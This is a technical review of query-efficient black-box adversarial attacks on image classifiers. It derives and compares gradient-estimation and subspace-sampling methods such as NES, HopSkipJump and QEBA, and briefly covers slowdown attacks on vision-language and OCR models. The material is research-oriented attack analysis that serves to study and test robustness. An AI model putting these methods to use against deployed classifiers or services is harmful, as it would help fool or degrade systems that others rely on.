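# Gradient estimation and subspace sampling in query-efficient black-box adversarial attacks

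## Background: attacking a classifier through its answers

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the standard illustration, which OpenAI retells, an attacker adds a small, carefully calculated perturbation to a photograph of a panda. The classifier then labels the picture a gibbon with high confidence, although a person still sees a panda. Adversarial examples are older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces early instances to 1988 and to work in 2004 on linear spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to construct such inputs for neural networks. According to NIST, building a model that resists adversarial examples without losing accuracy is still an open problem.

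The methods of 2013 required the attacker to have access to the model's internals. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs to a classifier and read its answers. The classifier under attack is called the target model, and one input together with its answer is called a query.

### The objective, and how to follow a gradient

A classifier receives an image as a vector x of m numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (Bhambri, Muku et al., 2019) lists the three datasets that researchers attack most often. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits of 28×28 pixels, so m = 784. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of 32×32 pixels, so m = 3,072. ImageNet contains larger photographs, and m = 150,528 for a model that takes them in colour at 224×224 pixels.

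Let y be the true label and L(x′, y) a loss, a number that grows as the classifier does worse on the altered image x′. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, write the attack as a constrained optimisation:

maximise L(x′, y) over x′, subject to ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

A convenient loss is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the true class. When this margin rises above zero, the classifier misclassifies the input. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) reverses the sign of this margin, so the attack succeeds when it falls below zero and fails if the query budget runs out first.

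The subscript p specifies how to measure the perturbation's size. The L2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. Limits on these two norms allow quite different perturbations. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and all 150,528 coordinates move by 0.05, the L∞ norm is 0.05, but the L2 norm is 0.05 × √150,528, about 19.4. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), a survey of 20 attacks, lists 0.05 as a common L∞ limit on ImageNet and 5 as a common L2 limit, so this perturbation would just meet the L∞ limit but exceed the L2 limit by a factor of almost four. Some papers instead report the mean squared error, which is the squared L2 norm divided by m.

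An attacker with full access to the model (the white-box case) can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The gradient has one entry per coordinate and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned it into an attack with a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

The sign appears because the L∞ limit lets each coordinate change by up to ε, independently of the others. To a first approximation, changing coordinate i by δᵢ changes the loss by δᵢgᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient's entry for that coordinate. The loss therefore rises most when every coordinate moves by the full ε in the direction of gᵢ's sign, and the increase is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gᵢ. Each term may be tiny, but the sum can be large because it has 150,528 terms. This is roughly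 why Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy attributed the vulnerability of neural networks to their near-linear behaviour.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the idea in smaller steps. Each round, the attacker recomputes the gradient and takes a step of size η along its sign (for L∞) or along the gradient scaled to length 1 (for L2). If the result is further than ε from x, the attacker moves it back to the nearest permitted point. In *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, Bhagoji, He and colleagues (2018) tried to push CIFAR-10 images into randomly chosen wrong classes with full access to the model. For one network, a single signed step worked on 23.5% of the images, while ten smaller steps worked on all of them.

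A black-box attacker cannot compute the gradient directly, because that requires the model's weights. Instead, the attacker perturbs the image, compares the model's answers and infers the slope. Doing this one coordinate at a time would take more than 150,000 queries for a single gradient on a 224×224 image, and PGD requires a new gradient at every step.

A poor gradient estimate is often enough for an attack to succeed. Ilyas and colleagues kept a random 20% of the true gradient signs for each of 1,000 ImageNet images and replaced the rest with random signs. One signed step with ε = 0.05 still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of the images. The cosine similarity between the altered and true sign vectors is only about 0.2, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The practical problem is therefore to reach a modest cosine similarity with few queries, which depends on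 the directions the attacker probes.

### What the attacker sees and what the attacker holds

With score feedback, the answer to a query includes class probabilities or similar numbers, so each query gives the attacker a value of the loss. With decision feedback, the answer is only the predicted label. Much of the literature calls these settings soft-label and hard-label, respectively. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) gives the example of photo-tagging apps, which label a user's pictures without providing scores. An API that returns scores for only the few most likely classes falls between the two settings. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of 164 attacks, think this is the most likely setting for a deployed classifier, but found only one attack designed for it.

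With decision feedback, small probes around a correctly classified image reveal nothing, because the label is the same in every direction. Attackers therefore start from an image that already gets the wrong label, move it towards the original until it reaches the boundary between the two labels, and then search along that boundary. The objective is now to minimise ‖x′ − x‖ while x′ stays misclassified. Small probes at the boundary can change the label, but each query gives only one bit, whether the label flipped, where a score would give a number. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that the strongest score-based attacks need dozens of queries, while decision-based ones need thousands.

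An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack must produce one particular label. Targeted attacks need many more queries. In Mahmood and Rathbun's compilation, P-RGF, an attack that uses score feedback, averages 328 queries untargeted and 5,498 targeted, on the same kind of network and under the same L∞ limit.

Attackers also differ in what they have before the first query. Auxiliary data are images that are neither the inputs under attack nor known to be the target's training data. A reference model (also called a surrogate or substitute) is another model that the attacker has trained or downloaded and whose gradients they can compute. Using either stretches the term "black-box". NIST classifies attacks as gray-box if the attacker has data distributed identically to the training data, and by that standard many attacks that their inventors call black-box are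 not. Suya and colleagues sort auxiliary data by quantity and by overlap with the target's training data. They found little work on attackers with many loosely related images, though they thought this was perhaps the most realistic case. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) later assumed a similar attacker, who has auxiliary images with a different distribution and different labels from the target's training data, plus a reference model with a different architecture.

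### Bases, projections and principal components

Many attacks probe only along a limited set of directions, and a little linear algebra is enough to follow them. Take images of just two pixels, so that m = 2 and every image is a point in the plane. The obvious basis has one vector per pixel, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Another is

u₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and u₂ = (1, −1)/√2

Adding u₁ brightens both pixels, while adding u₂ brightens one and darkens the other. Either pair is an orthonormal basis, so each vector has length 1 and the two are at right angles. The amount of g that lies along u₁ is the dot product g·u₁, and the projection of g onto u₁ is (g·u₁)u₁, the point on the line through u₁ that is nearest to g. The projection of g onto a subspace with n orthonormal basis vectors is the sum of n such terms, one for each basis vector.

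Principal component analysis (PCA) finds an orthonormal basis that fits a set of data. Suppose the attacker has four two-pixel images: (8, 6), (6, 8), (4, 2) and (2, 4). Their mean is (5, 5), and subtracting it leaves (3, 1), (1, 3), (−1, −3) and (−3, −1). The leading principal component is the unit vector along which the squared lengths of the projections have the largest sum. Here that vector is u₁, with a sum of 32, and u₂ accounts for the remaining 8. So u₁ accounts for 80% of the variation, as expected when neighbouring pixels tend to be bright or dark together.

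Singular value decomposition gives the same result by factoring a matrix. If the rows of a matrix A are the four centred images, then A = UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal matrices and Σ is zero except for the singular values on its diagonal. The columns of V are the principal components u₁ and u₂. The singular values are √32 and √8, about 5.7 and 2.8, which are the square roots of the totals above. Setting the smaller one to zero gives an approximation of A that uses one direction instead of two. An attacker can also decompose a matrix whose rows are gradients.

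Subspace sampling keeps n of the basis vectors and draws every probe from their combinations. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Spanning attack*, give a recipe that fits nearly any existing attack: draw n random weights w₁ to wₙ and perturb the image along

√(m/n) · (w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ)

The square root keeps the expected length equal to that of a random vector in the full space, so the rest of the attack can run unchanged.

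Whether this helps depends on the target's gradient. Suppose the attacker keeps only u₁, which explains 80% of the variation in the data. If the gradient is (4, 3), with length 5, its projection onto u₁ has length 7/√2, or about 4.95. The captured share ρ, the projection's length divided by the gradient's length, is then 0.99. If the gradient is (4, −3), also of length 5, the projection has length 0.71 and ρ is 0.14, even though the data are the same. PCA on images finds the directions in which images vary, but whether the loss also varies in those directions is an empirical question. This matters because no estimate built inside the subspace can have a cosine similarity with the true gradient above ρ, however many queries the attacker makes.

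### Counting queries, and one way to miscount them

NIST calls reducing the number of queries the primary challenge of black-box attacks. Commercial APIs charge for queries and may limit their rate, and a burst of near-identical images can raise an alarm. Suya and colleagues note, however, that queries are unlimited when the model runs on the attacker's own hardware inside an encrypted enclave. Query efficiency also matters to defenders because, as Wang and colleagues warn, a model may look robust only because the attack used to test it was inefficient. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* put earlier targeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers at around a million queries or more. NIST now describes recent techniques as typically needing fewer than 1,000, though not all of them tackle equally hard tasks.

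Papers mainly measure an attack by its success rate within a query budget, but they define success differently. Mahmood and Rathbun separate three conditions: the classifier errs, the attack stays within its budget, and the perturbation stays within ε. They compare ZO-ADMM, with a success rate of 100% (98% in their own table), to the Square attack, with 92.2%, both untargeted and on the same network architecture. ZO-ADMM's rate counts any misclassified image, however large the perturbation, while Square's counts only those whose perturbation is within an L2 limit, so the higher rate doesn't show that ZO-ADMM is the stronger attack.

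Papers report the mean or median number of queries alongside the success rate. A few images that need many queries can raise the mean far above the median, so the two measures may rank two attacks differently. For attacks that use decision feedback, the usual measure is the distortion remaining after a fixed number of queries, because the attacker has a misclassified image from the start. The median distortion alone does not show how many images reached a distortion within a useful limit.

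Most papers average the number of queries over successful attacks only, which can make a method look more efficient because it fails on the hard images. Ilyas and colleagues compared two attacks on ImageNet with a limit of 10,000 queries. NES estimates each gradient from scratch, while their own variant reuses information from the previous step.

| L∞ attack | Mean queries, successes only | Failure rate | Mean queries on images NES solved |
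|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1,735 | 22.2% | 1,735 |
| Variant with carry-over | 1,781 | 11.6% | 1,214 |

The variant is slightly slower than NES when each attack's mean query count includes only its own successes, but it is 30% faster on the images that NES solved. The difference comes from the extra images that only the variant solved. If the variant also solved every image NES did, those extra images took about 5,900 queries each, which raises its mean, while NES's mean leaves out its failures on them. Counting every failure as the full 10,000 queries gives means of about 3,570 for NES and 2,730 for the variant. A mean query count is therefore close to useless for comparing attacks without the failure rate, and a fair comparison uses the same images for both.

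### Five answers to where the directions should come from

Some researchers sample the whole input space, because any restriction may exclude part of the gradient. Others restrict the probes to a fixed subspace defined without data, such as smooth or blocky patterns, and rely on image gradients having the same coarse structure. Others learn the subspace from auxiliary images, with PCA or a neural network. An attacker with a reference model can use its gradients as a guess at the target's. Attackers can also skip gradient estimation and try one change at a time, keeping each change that moves the classifier's answer in the right direction.

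## The case for sampling every input direction

An attacker who samples only a subspace has to guess where the gradient lies, and a bad guess limits every estimate to a low captured share ρ. Sampling the whole input space avoids the guess, because ρ is then 1. Given enough queries, the estimate can come as close to the true gradient as the attacker likes, on any model and any kind of input, without auxiliary data, a reference model or other preparation. This matters particularly when testing a defence, because if a defended model resists an attack that probes only smooth patterns, the tester cannot tell whether the model is robust or whether its gradient lies mostly in patterns the attack never tries.

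The drawback is the number of queries, and a short calculation shows how large it is.

### One coordinate at a time

The most direct way to estimate a gradient is by finite differences. The attacker raises one coordinate slightly, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the two losses:

gᵢ ≈ [L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here eᵢ is the vector with a 1 in coordinate i and zeros elsewhere, and h is a small constant. Probing on both sides cancels the effect of the loss's curvature, so the error shrinks with h² instead of h. Estimating the full gradient takes 2m queries, which is 1,568 for an MNIST digit and 301,056 for a 224×224 colour photograph. A one-sided version that reuses L(x) needs m + 1 queries but is less accurate.

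Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, turned finite differences into an attack on deep neural networks. The name stands for zeroth-order optimisation, or optimisation from function values alone. The attack uses coordinate descent, so it never computes a whole gradient. It picks a coordinate at random, estimates its slope with two queries, and adjusts it immediately before moving on to another. In practice it handles 128 coordinates per round, and the standard Adam rule sets the size of each adjustment from that coordinate's past slopes. The objective adds the squared L2 size of the perturbation to a constant times the margin between the classes. ZOO computes the margin from log probabilities because a confident classifier gives nearly all the probability to one class, so the raw probabilities hardly change.

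On MNIST and CIFAR-10, ZOO searched the full input space and performed nearly as well as the Carlini–Wagner attack, which has full access to the model. All its untargeted attacks succeeded, with an average L2 distortion on CIFAR-10 of 0.200, against 0.180 for Carlini–Wagner. Its targeted attacks succeeded 98.9% of the time on MNIST and 96.8% on CIFAR-10. An attacker who can make enough queries therefore loses very little by not having the gradient, but few attackers could make that many. A full run on MNIST takes 768,000 queries (3,000 rounds of 128 coordinates, at two queries each). The attack tries up to nine values of the constant in its objective, with one run for each, although it stops a run early if the loss stalls.

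On ImageNet, Chen, Zhang and colleagues stopped searching the full input space. Their target, Inception-v3, takes 299×299-pixel images, so m = 268,203 and estimating one full gradient would take 536,406 queries. They instead optimised a 32×32 colour pattern and enlarged it to the size of the image. This fooled the classifier on 88.9% of 150 images, with a limit of 384,000 queries per image.

One failure was a photograph of a bagel, for which they could not find even an untargeted attack in the small space. In a longer run, they let the pattern grow to 64×64 and later 128×128, and the classifier labelled the bagel a grand piano, a class it had originally given a probability of 0.0006%. The same run without the gradual enlargement failed. The small space may have excluded the directions that this image needed, although the first attempt also had a much smaller budget. The larger space contained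 a solution, but the attack could not find it in time without starting in the small one.

### All coordinates at once

An attacker can also perturb every coordinate in the same query. Let u be a random vector whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Two queries give the slope of the loss along u, which is approximately g·u. Multiplying this slope by u gives a vector whose i-th entry is the sum over j of gⱼuⱼuᵢ. On average every term with j ≠ i vanishes and the remaining one equals gᵢ, so the average over many directions is the gradient itself. With B directions the estimate is

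ĝ = (1/2σB) · Σ [L(x + σu_b) − L(x − σu_b)] · u_b

where the sum runs over b = 1 to B and σ sets the size of the probes.

This estimator has several names. In SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), which James Spall published in 1992, each entry of u is typically +1 or −1, chosen at random. Yurii Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny's random gradient-free method and NES (natural evolution strategies) both use normally distributed entries.

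NES derives the formula differently. It maximises the average loss over random images θ = x + σu around x, where u is normally distributed. Moving x changes only how likely each θ is, and the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to x is u/σ. The gradient of the average loss is therefore the average of L(x + σu)·u/σ. This uses values of L but not its derivatives, so the method is still valid when the loss has jumps.

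One query per direction would be enough in principle, but pairing x + σu with x − σu makes the estimate much less noisy in practice. Suppose the loss is 2 at x, 2.003 at x + σu and 1.997 at x − σu, with σ = 0.001. The unpaired term is 2.003/0.001 = 2,003 times u. Of this, 2,000 times u comes from the loss at x, which is unrelated to the slope and averages out only over a great many directions. The paired term is 0.006/0.002 = 3 times u, which reflects only the slope.

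*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* combined NES with projected gradient descent, using 50 queries (25 pairs) for each gradient. The attack tried to make Inception-v3 classify 1,000 ImageNet images as randomly chosen wrong classes under an L∞ limit of 0.05. It succeeded on 99.2% of them with a median of 11,650 queries, about 2% of the number needed to estimate a single coordinate-wise gradient on the same network.

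### How accurate are B random directions?

Let u₁ to u_B be orthonormal directions with a random orientation, and suppose the attacker measures every slope g·u_b exactly. The best estimate from these slopes is the projection of g onto the subspace that the directions span:

ĝ = (g·u₁)u₁ + … + (g·u_B)u_B

The cosine of the angle between a vector and its projection is the ratio of their lengths, so

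cos²(ĝ, g) = [(g·u₁)² + … + (g·u_B)²] / ‖g‖²

Another m − B directions complete an orthonormal basis of the whole space. The squared terms for all m directions, each divided by ‖g‖², sum to 1. Because the orientation is random, every term has the same average, 1/m. The attacker has B of them, so the average squared cosine is B/m, and the cosine is about √(B/m).

| Directions (B) | MNIST (m = 784) | CIFAR-10 (m = 3,072) | ImageNet (m = 150,528) |
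|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.008 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.026 |
| 784 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.072 |

The cosine grows with the square root of the number of directions probed, so the first directions raise it the most. Probing 1% of the dimensions gives a cosine of 0.1, but reaching 0.2 requires probing 4%.

If the entries of the gradient are roughly normally distributed, one signed step along an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is c raises the loss, to a first approximation, by a fraction c of what the true signs would achieve. The 20%-of-signs experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, in which a single step fooled the classifier on most images, corresponds to c = 0.2. To match that with random directions, the attacker needs B/m = 0.04, or about 6,000 directions on a 224×224 image. The experiment therefore supports full-space sampling to the extent that 4% of the directions can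 be enough, but a single step still takes 12,000 queries, two per direction.

Splitting the directions over many steps does not reduce the number needed. The NES attack used 25 directions per step on Inception-v3, which gives each estimate a cosine of only about 0.01. The attack still works because the errors of different steps are independent and partly cancel, while the small components along the gradient add up. As long as the gradient stays roughly constant, T steps of equal length, each using B directions, produce a perturbation with a cosine of about √(TB/m), the same as if the attacker had used all the directions for a single estimate. The median attack used 11,650 queries, with about 233 steps and 5,825 directions, which gives a cosine of 0.15.

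The same reasoning helps explain why random directions beat single coordinates. Under an L2 limit neither choice has an advantage, because a random set of B coordinates is also orthonormal and has the same average squared cosine, B/m. Under an L∞ limit, dense directions do much better. An attacker who has probed 128 coordinates of an Inception-v3 image can move only those 128, which achieves about 0.05% of the available increase in the loss. With 128 dense directions, the attacker has a weak hint about the sign of every coordinate and can move them all, achieving about 2.2%. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* puts the advantage of NES over earlier gradient-estimation attacks such as ZOO at two to three orders of magnitude. Part of that gap arises because ZOO tries to minimise the L2 distortion, while NES only has to stay within a limit.

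### Optimal for a gradient that could be anything

Could a cleverer calculation get more out of the same queries? Ilyas and colleagues treated this as a problem in linear regression. Put the B directions into the rows of a matrix A and the measured slopes into a vector y, so that Ag = y. With fewer equations than unknowns, infinitely many gradients fit the measurements. The minimum-norm least-squares solution is the shortest of them:

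ĝ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹y

The NES estimate is Aᵀy, up to scaling. It differs from the least-squares estimate, Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹y, only by the factor (AAᵀ)⁻¹. The entries of AAᵀ are the dot products between the sampled directions. In high dimensions, random vectors are nearly orthogonal, so if they also have length close to 1, AAᵀ is close to the identity matrix and the two estimates nearly coincide.

Ilyas and colleagues prove a bound on the difference between the least-squares and NES estimates' inner products with the gradient g, and the bound shrinks as B/m falls. Their worked example is less convincing than the theorem. For 100 queries and 300,000 dimensions, the bound is 1.25‖g‖², but the difference could not exceed ‖g‖² anyway, because the least-squares estimate is a projection of g, so its inner product with g is at most ‖g‖², and the NES estimate's inner product with g cannot be negative.

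A direct calculation supports the conclusion better. With normally distributed directions and exact slopes, the cosine is about √(B/(m + B + 1)) for NES and √(B/m) for least squares. For B = 100 on a 224×224 image, both round to 0.026. The difference becomes important only as B approaches m. At B = m, least squares recovers the gradient exactly, while NES reaches a cosine of about 0.71.

Least squares gives the best estimate of the gradient if every orientation of the gradient is equally likely. The measurements determine only the part of the gradient that lies in the span of the B directions, and least squares sets the rest to zero. Zero is the best guess because any other value is as likely to point the wrong way as the right way. Under the same assumption, no other set of B orthonormal directions would do better on average. Ilyas and colleagues also show formally that least squares has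 the smallest variance of any unbiased estimator when the measurements contain normally distributed noise, and that the minimum-norm version has the smallest variance among estimators that fit the measurements exactly.

All of this assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the gradient. Ilyas and colleagues stress this assumption, then beat NES by using the similarity between gradients at neighbouring pixels and at successive steps. The theorems therefore apply only to attackers without such prior knowledge, for whom NES is close to optimal.

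Ilyas and colleagues also checked whether the gradients of 5,000 ImageNet images are sparse, meaning that a few vectors of a known basis carry most of each gradient. If they were, an attacker could estimate them with compressed sensing, which recovers sparse signals from a small number of measurements without knowing in advance which vectors matter. The gradients were not significantly sparse in any of the three bases tested: single pixels, wavelets and principal components. This is some support for sampling every direction, though a gradient that is not sparse may still lie mostly within a subspace of a few thousand dimensions.

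### When the answer is only a label

NES needs a number for each query, but decision feedback provides only a label. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* adds random noise to the image many times, counts how often the target label appears, and uses that count as the score for NES. Each score takes many queries, and the median query count rose to 2.8 million, with a success rate of 90%.

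Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, found a much cheaper method, which estimates the gradient directly from the labels. For an untargeted attack, it blends the original image with more and more random noise until the classifier errs. For a targeted attack, it starts from an image of the target class. A binary search along the line to the original then brings the image up to the boundary between the two labels, and the attack repeats three steps:

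1. **Estimate.** The attacker adds B small random perturbations u_b to the boundary image. Each answer counts as φ_b = +1 if the label is still wrong in the desired way and −1 if it is not. The average of φ_b·u_b is the estimate of the gradient.
2. **Step.** The attacker moves along the estimate, away from the boundary and into the wrong class. The step starts large, and the attacker halves it until the result is still misclassified.
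3. **Return.** Another binary search along the line to the original image finds the boundary again, ideally at a smaller distance than before.

The binary search always stops slightly on the adversarial side of the boundary, so +1 answers tend to outnumber −1 answers. To correct for this, HopSkipJump subtracts the average answer from each φ_b. It starts with B = 100 and increases B in proportion to the square root of the step number, so later estimates are more accurate.

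Chen, Jordan and Wainwright prove that the direction of the expected estimate approaches the true gradient as the probes get smaller. This concerns the average over infinitely many probes, and an estimate from 100 queries is far worse. Its accuracy follows from a small change to the derivation above. Let a_b be the cosine between the gradient and u_b, with orthonormal directions as before. With exact slopes, each direction enters the estimate with weight a_b. With labels, it enters with weight +1 or −1, according to the sign of a_b. The sum of these signed directions has length √B, and its component along the gradient is |a₁| + … + |a_B|. The cosine is therefore this sum divided by √B, or on average √B times the mean of |a_b|. In a space of many dimensions, a_b is close to normally distributed with variance 1/m, and the mean absolute value of such a variable is √(2/π)/√m. Hence

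cos(ĝ, g) ≈ √(2/π) · √(B/m) ≈ 0.80 · √(B/m)

Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) prove a version of this result in *QEBA*, with a constant between 2/π and 1 in place of 0.80. They calculate that 100 queries on a 224×224 image give a cosine of only about 0.02, which is their argument against sampling the full space.

Discarding the size of every slope thus lowers the cosine by only 20%. Labels still do slightly better per query than paired probes, because a label takes one query and a paired slope takes two. Q queries give a cosine of about 0.80·√(Q/m) with labels and 0.71·√(Q/m) with paired scores. Decision-based attacks presumably need more queries mainly because the estimate is valid only next to the boundary, so the attacker has to start from a heavily distorted image and gradually work back towards the original.

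The median L2 distances that Chen, Jordan and Wainwright report for ImageNet show how long this takes. They attacked ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Boundary Attack, one of the two older methods in the comparison, takes random steps and keeps those that preserve the wrong label.

| Attack on ResNet-50 | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, untargeted | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
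| Opt, untargeted | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| HopSkipJump, untargeted | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| HopSkipJump, targeted | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

The median untargeted HopSkipJump attack meets a common L2 limit of 5 after between 1,000 and 5,000 queries, while the median targeted attack still exceeds it after 20,000. HopSkipJump converged quickly on MNIST but had not converged on ImageNet after 25,000 queries. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright conjecture that the input dimension is part of the reason, which agrees with the formula.

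The same experiments provide some of the best evidence for an attack that makes few assumptions. Defensive distillation trains a network in a way that leaves its gradients too small for some attacks to use. On a distilled MNIST network, HopSkipJump succeeded within an L∞ distance of 0.3 on 86% of images with 1,000 queries and on 99% with 50,000. It can succeed because labels still change at the decision boundary, even where the gradient is useless to an attacker with full access to the network.

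The Opt attack in the table uses a different objective, and *Sign-OPT* (2019) optimises that objective with far fewer queries. The attacker searches over directions θ from the original image instead of over images. Let d(θ) be the distance from the original along θ at which the label changes. The best adversarial example lies along the θ with the smallest d(θ). Unlike a label, d(θ) usually changes smoothly, so the attacker can estimate its gradient with random perturbations of θ. But measuring d(θ) for each perturbation requires a binary search, which takes many queries.

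*Sign-OPT* replaces the measurement with a single query. The attacker changes θ slightly to θ′ and tests the image at the old distance d(θ) along θ′. A wrong label there normally means that d has fallen, and a right label means that it has risen. The attacker multiplies each perturbation by the sign of the change in d and averages the results, much as HopSkipJump does. *Sign-OPT* reports needing 5 to 10 times fewer queries than the best earlier attacks, some of which needed more than 20,000 per image. But θ has as many entries as the image, so random perturbations of θ are subject to the same √(B/m).

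### Does the cost depend on the size of the image?

Full-space estimators are still used, mostly against new kinds of models for which nobody has established a good subspace. *VLMInferSlow* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used NES to slow down vision-language models. The aim was to make the model's description of an image as long as possible, because each additional word requires more computation. The objective combined output length with two terms computed from the probabilities of the generated tokens (words or pieces of words). The attack used five paired directions per step for 500 steps, or 5,000 queries per image.

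VLMInferSlow made the output of Flamingo, one of its four main target models, 128% longer on average. A white-box attack called Verbose Images made it 122% longer, and did better than VLMInferSlow on two of the other three models. The comparison is not quite even, because VLMInferSlow ran for ten times as many steps and its perturbations on Flamingo were larger, with an average L2 norm of 10.6 against 7.1. VLMInferSlow also needs token probabilities, which many services do not return. When output length was the only objective, the increase on Flamingo was 64%, which is still considerable for an attack that uses no knowledge of the model.

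In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked DeepSeek-OCR, a model that transcribes images of documents, using only the text it returned. Their loss is the similarity between the new transcription and the original one. Each step queries the model twice for each of four random directions and once more to check the result, so an attack with 20 steps and one initial query makes at most 181 queries per page. They describe the number of queries their estimator needs as "independent of the image dimension" and conclude that the attack is practical under a tight query budget.

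The number of queries per step does not depend on the image size, because the attacker chooses B, but the accuracy of the gradient estimate does. If someone scans the same page at twice the resolution, the number of pixels quadruples. Four directions still use eight queries, but the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient halves. Restoring it takes four times as many directions. The attacker can use them all in one step or spread them over several, but the total grows in proportion to m. For a colour image of 1024×1024 pixels, the base size in Sun and colleagues' model settings, m is about 3.1 million. Four directions then give a cosine of about 0.001, and all 80 directions of a complete attack give about 0.005.

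Their results so far fit this. They counted an attack as successful if the similarity fell to 0.05 or less, and none of the nine pilot pages reached that threshold. Factors other than the low cosine could also explain the failures. The system rounds each image to 8 bits per colour channel and compresses it as a JPEG before the model reads it, which can erase a small probe, and the similarity of two texts changes in jumps. On a demonstration page outside the pilot, the attack did send the model into a loop, and the transcription grew from 7,775 to 27,411 characters, with a similarity of 0.057.

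*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* has added to the confusion by giving a bound for NES in which the image dimension does not appear. Wang, Yao and colleagues cite this bound as theoretical support for their estimator. It guarantees that, with enough directions, the length of the estimate is close to that of the true gradient. Strictly, the lemma behind it applies to the list of B measured slopes, and the NES estimate is far longer than the gradient when B is much smaller than m. An attacker can tell how steep the loss is from a few dozen random slopes, whatever the dimension, but needs a number of slopes proportional to m to find the direction in which it is steep. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their method is query-intensive despite using a fixed number of queries per step, and they list a search in fewer dimensions among the improvements to try next.

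## The case for fixed subspaces that need no data

Sampling the full space takes many queries because it treats all m directions as equally promising. An attacker who expects the gradient to lie mostly in certain directions can draw every probe from those, so that each query gives more information about the gradient. With images, the attacker has reason to expect this before the attack begins. Neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, convolutional networks process them together, and the gradient's entries at neighbouring pixels also tend to be alike. Patterns that vary slowly across the image should therefore contain a disproportionately large share of the gradient. The attacker can construct these patterns from the image's dimensions alone, without auxiliary data or a reference model.

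### How much of the gradient a subspace must hold

QEBA, the attack that Li and colleagues built on their argument against full-space sampling, is HopSkipJump with one main change. It draws the perturbations at the decision boundary from a subspace with n orthonormal basis vectors. As the probes get smaller, the expected cosine similarity between the estimate and the gradient approaches

E[cos(ĝ, g)] = c · ρ · √(B/n)

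Here ρ is the captured share, B is the number of directions, and c is the constant for label-only answers from the previous section, which is about 0.80 when n is large.

The proof splits the cosine into two factors. Let Pg be the projection of g onto the subspace. The rest of g is at right angles to the subspace, so it adds nothing to the dot product with an estimate that lies inside, and ĝ·g = ĝ·Pg. Dividing by the lengths of ĝ and g gives

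cos(ĝ, g) = (‖Pg‖/‖g‖) · cos(ĝ, Pg) = ρ · cos(ĝ, Pg)

Inside the subspace, the attacker estimates Pg from random directions in n dimensions, so the earlier result for labels gives c·√(B/n). With exact slopes instead of labels, the same argument holds with c = 1.

The full space gives c·√(B/m), so the subspace does better when

ρ² > n/m

The left side is the fraction of the gradient's squared length that lies in the subspace, and the right side is the fraction of the dimensions. A useful subspace must therefore contain more than its proportional share of the gradient's squared length. Because the cosine grows with the square root of the number of queries, restricting the probes to the subspace has the same effect as multiplying the number of queries by ρ²·m/n. A randomly oriented subspace has ρ² ≈ n/m, so it saves no queries.

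Li and colleagues give an example with m = 150,528, B = 100 and a subspace of n = 9,408 dimensions, one sixteenth of the total. In their experiments, a subspace of this size could reach ρ = 0.5, which means it contained a quarter of the gradient's squared length. The full space gives a cosine of 0.80 × √(100/150,528), or about 0.02. The subspace gives 0.80 × 0.5 × √(100/9,408), or about 0.04, which is twice as large. Doubling the cosine in the full space would require four times as many queries. *QEBA* reports 0.06 for the subspace, but its own formula yields only about 0.05 even with the largest possible constant, c = 1.

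The advantage is limited. The subspace contains only 9,408 orthogonal directions, and an attacker who has used all of them has a cosine of about 0.40. Repeating the process with freshly rotated directions averages out the error from using labels, but the cosine cannot exceed ρ = 0.5. An attacker in the full space reaches 0.40 with about 37,600 directions and can keep improving. The limit hardly matters for a single gradient estimate, because few attackers would use 9,408 queries on one. It matters more for the whole attack, since every step and the final perturbation stay in the same subspace.

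Restricting probes to a subspace also helps when they can't be made very small. The formula holds for very small probes, but many systems round images to 8 bits per channel, which limits how far an attacker can shrink them. With larger probes, the boundary's curvature can produce the wrong label for directions nearly parallel to the boundary, and in many dimensions almost every random direction is nearly parallel. Li and colleagues bound the resulting loss in cosine. If labels become unreliable once a probe's cosine with the gradient falls below 0.001, their bound guarantees the full-space attacker at least 85% of the limiting cosine. In the subspace, the relevant gradient is Pg, which is half as long, so the threshold doubles to 0.002, but the guarantee still rises to 96%. (The printed theorem uses the length of the whole gradient here, which is slightly too generous.) The subspace does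 better under the same condition as before, ρ² > n/m.

### Random groups and tiles

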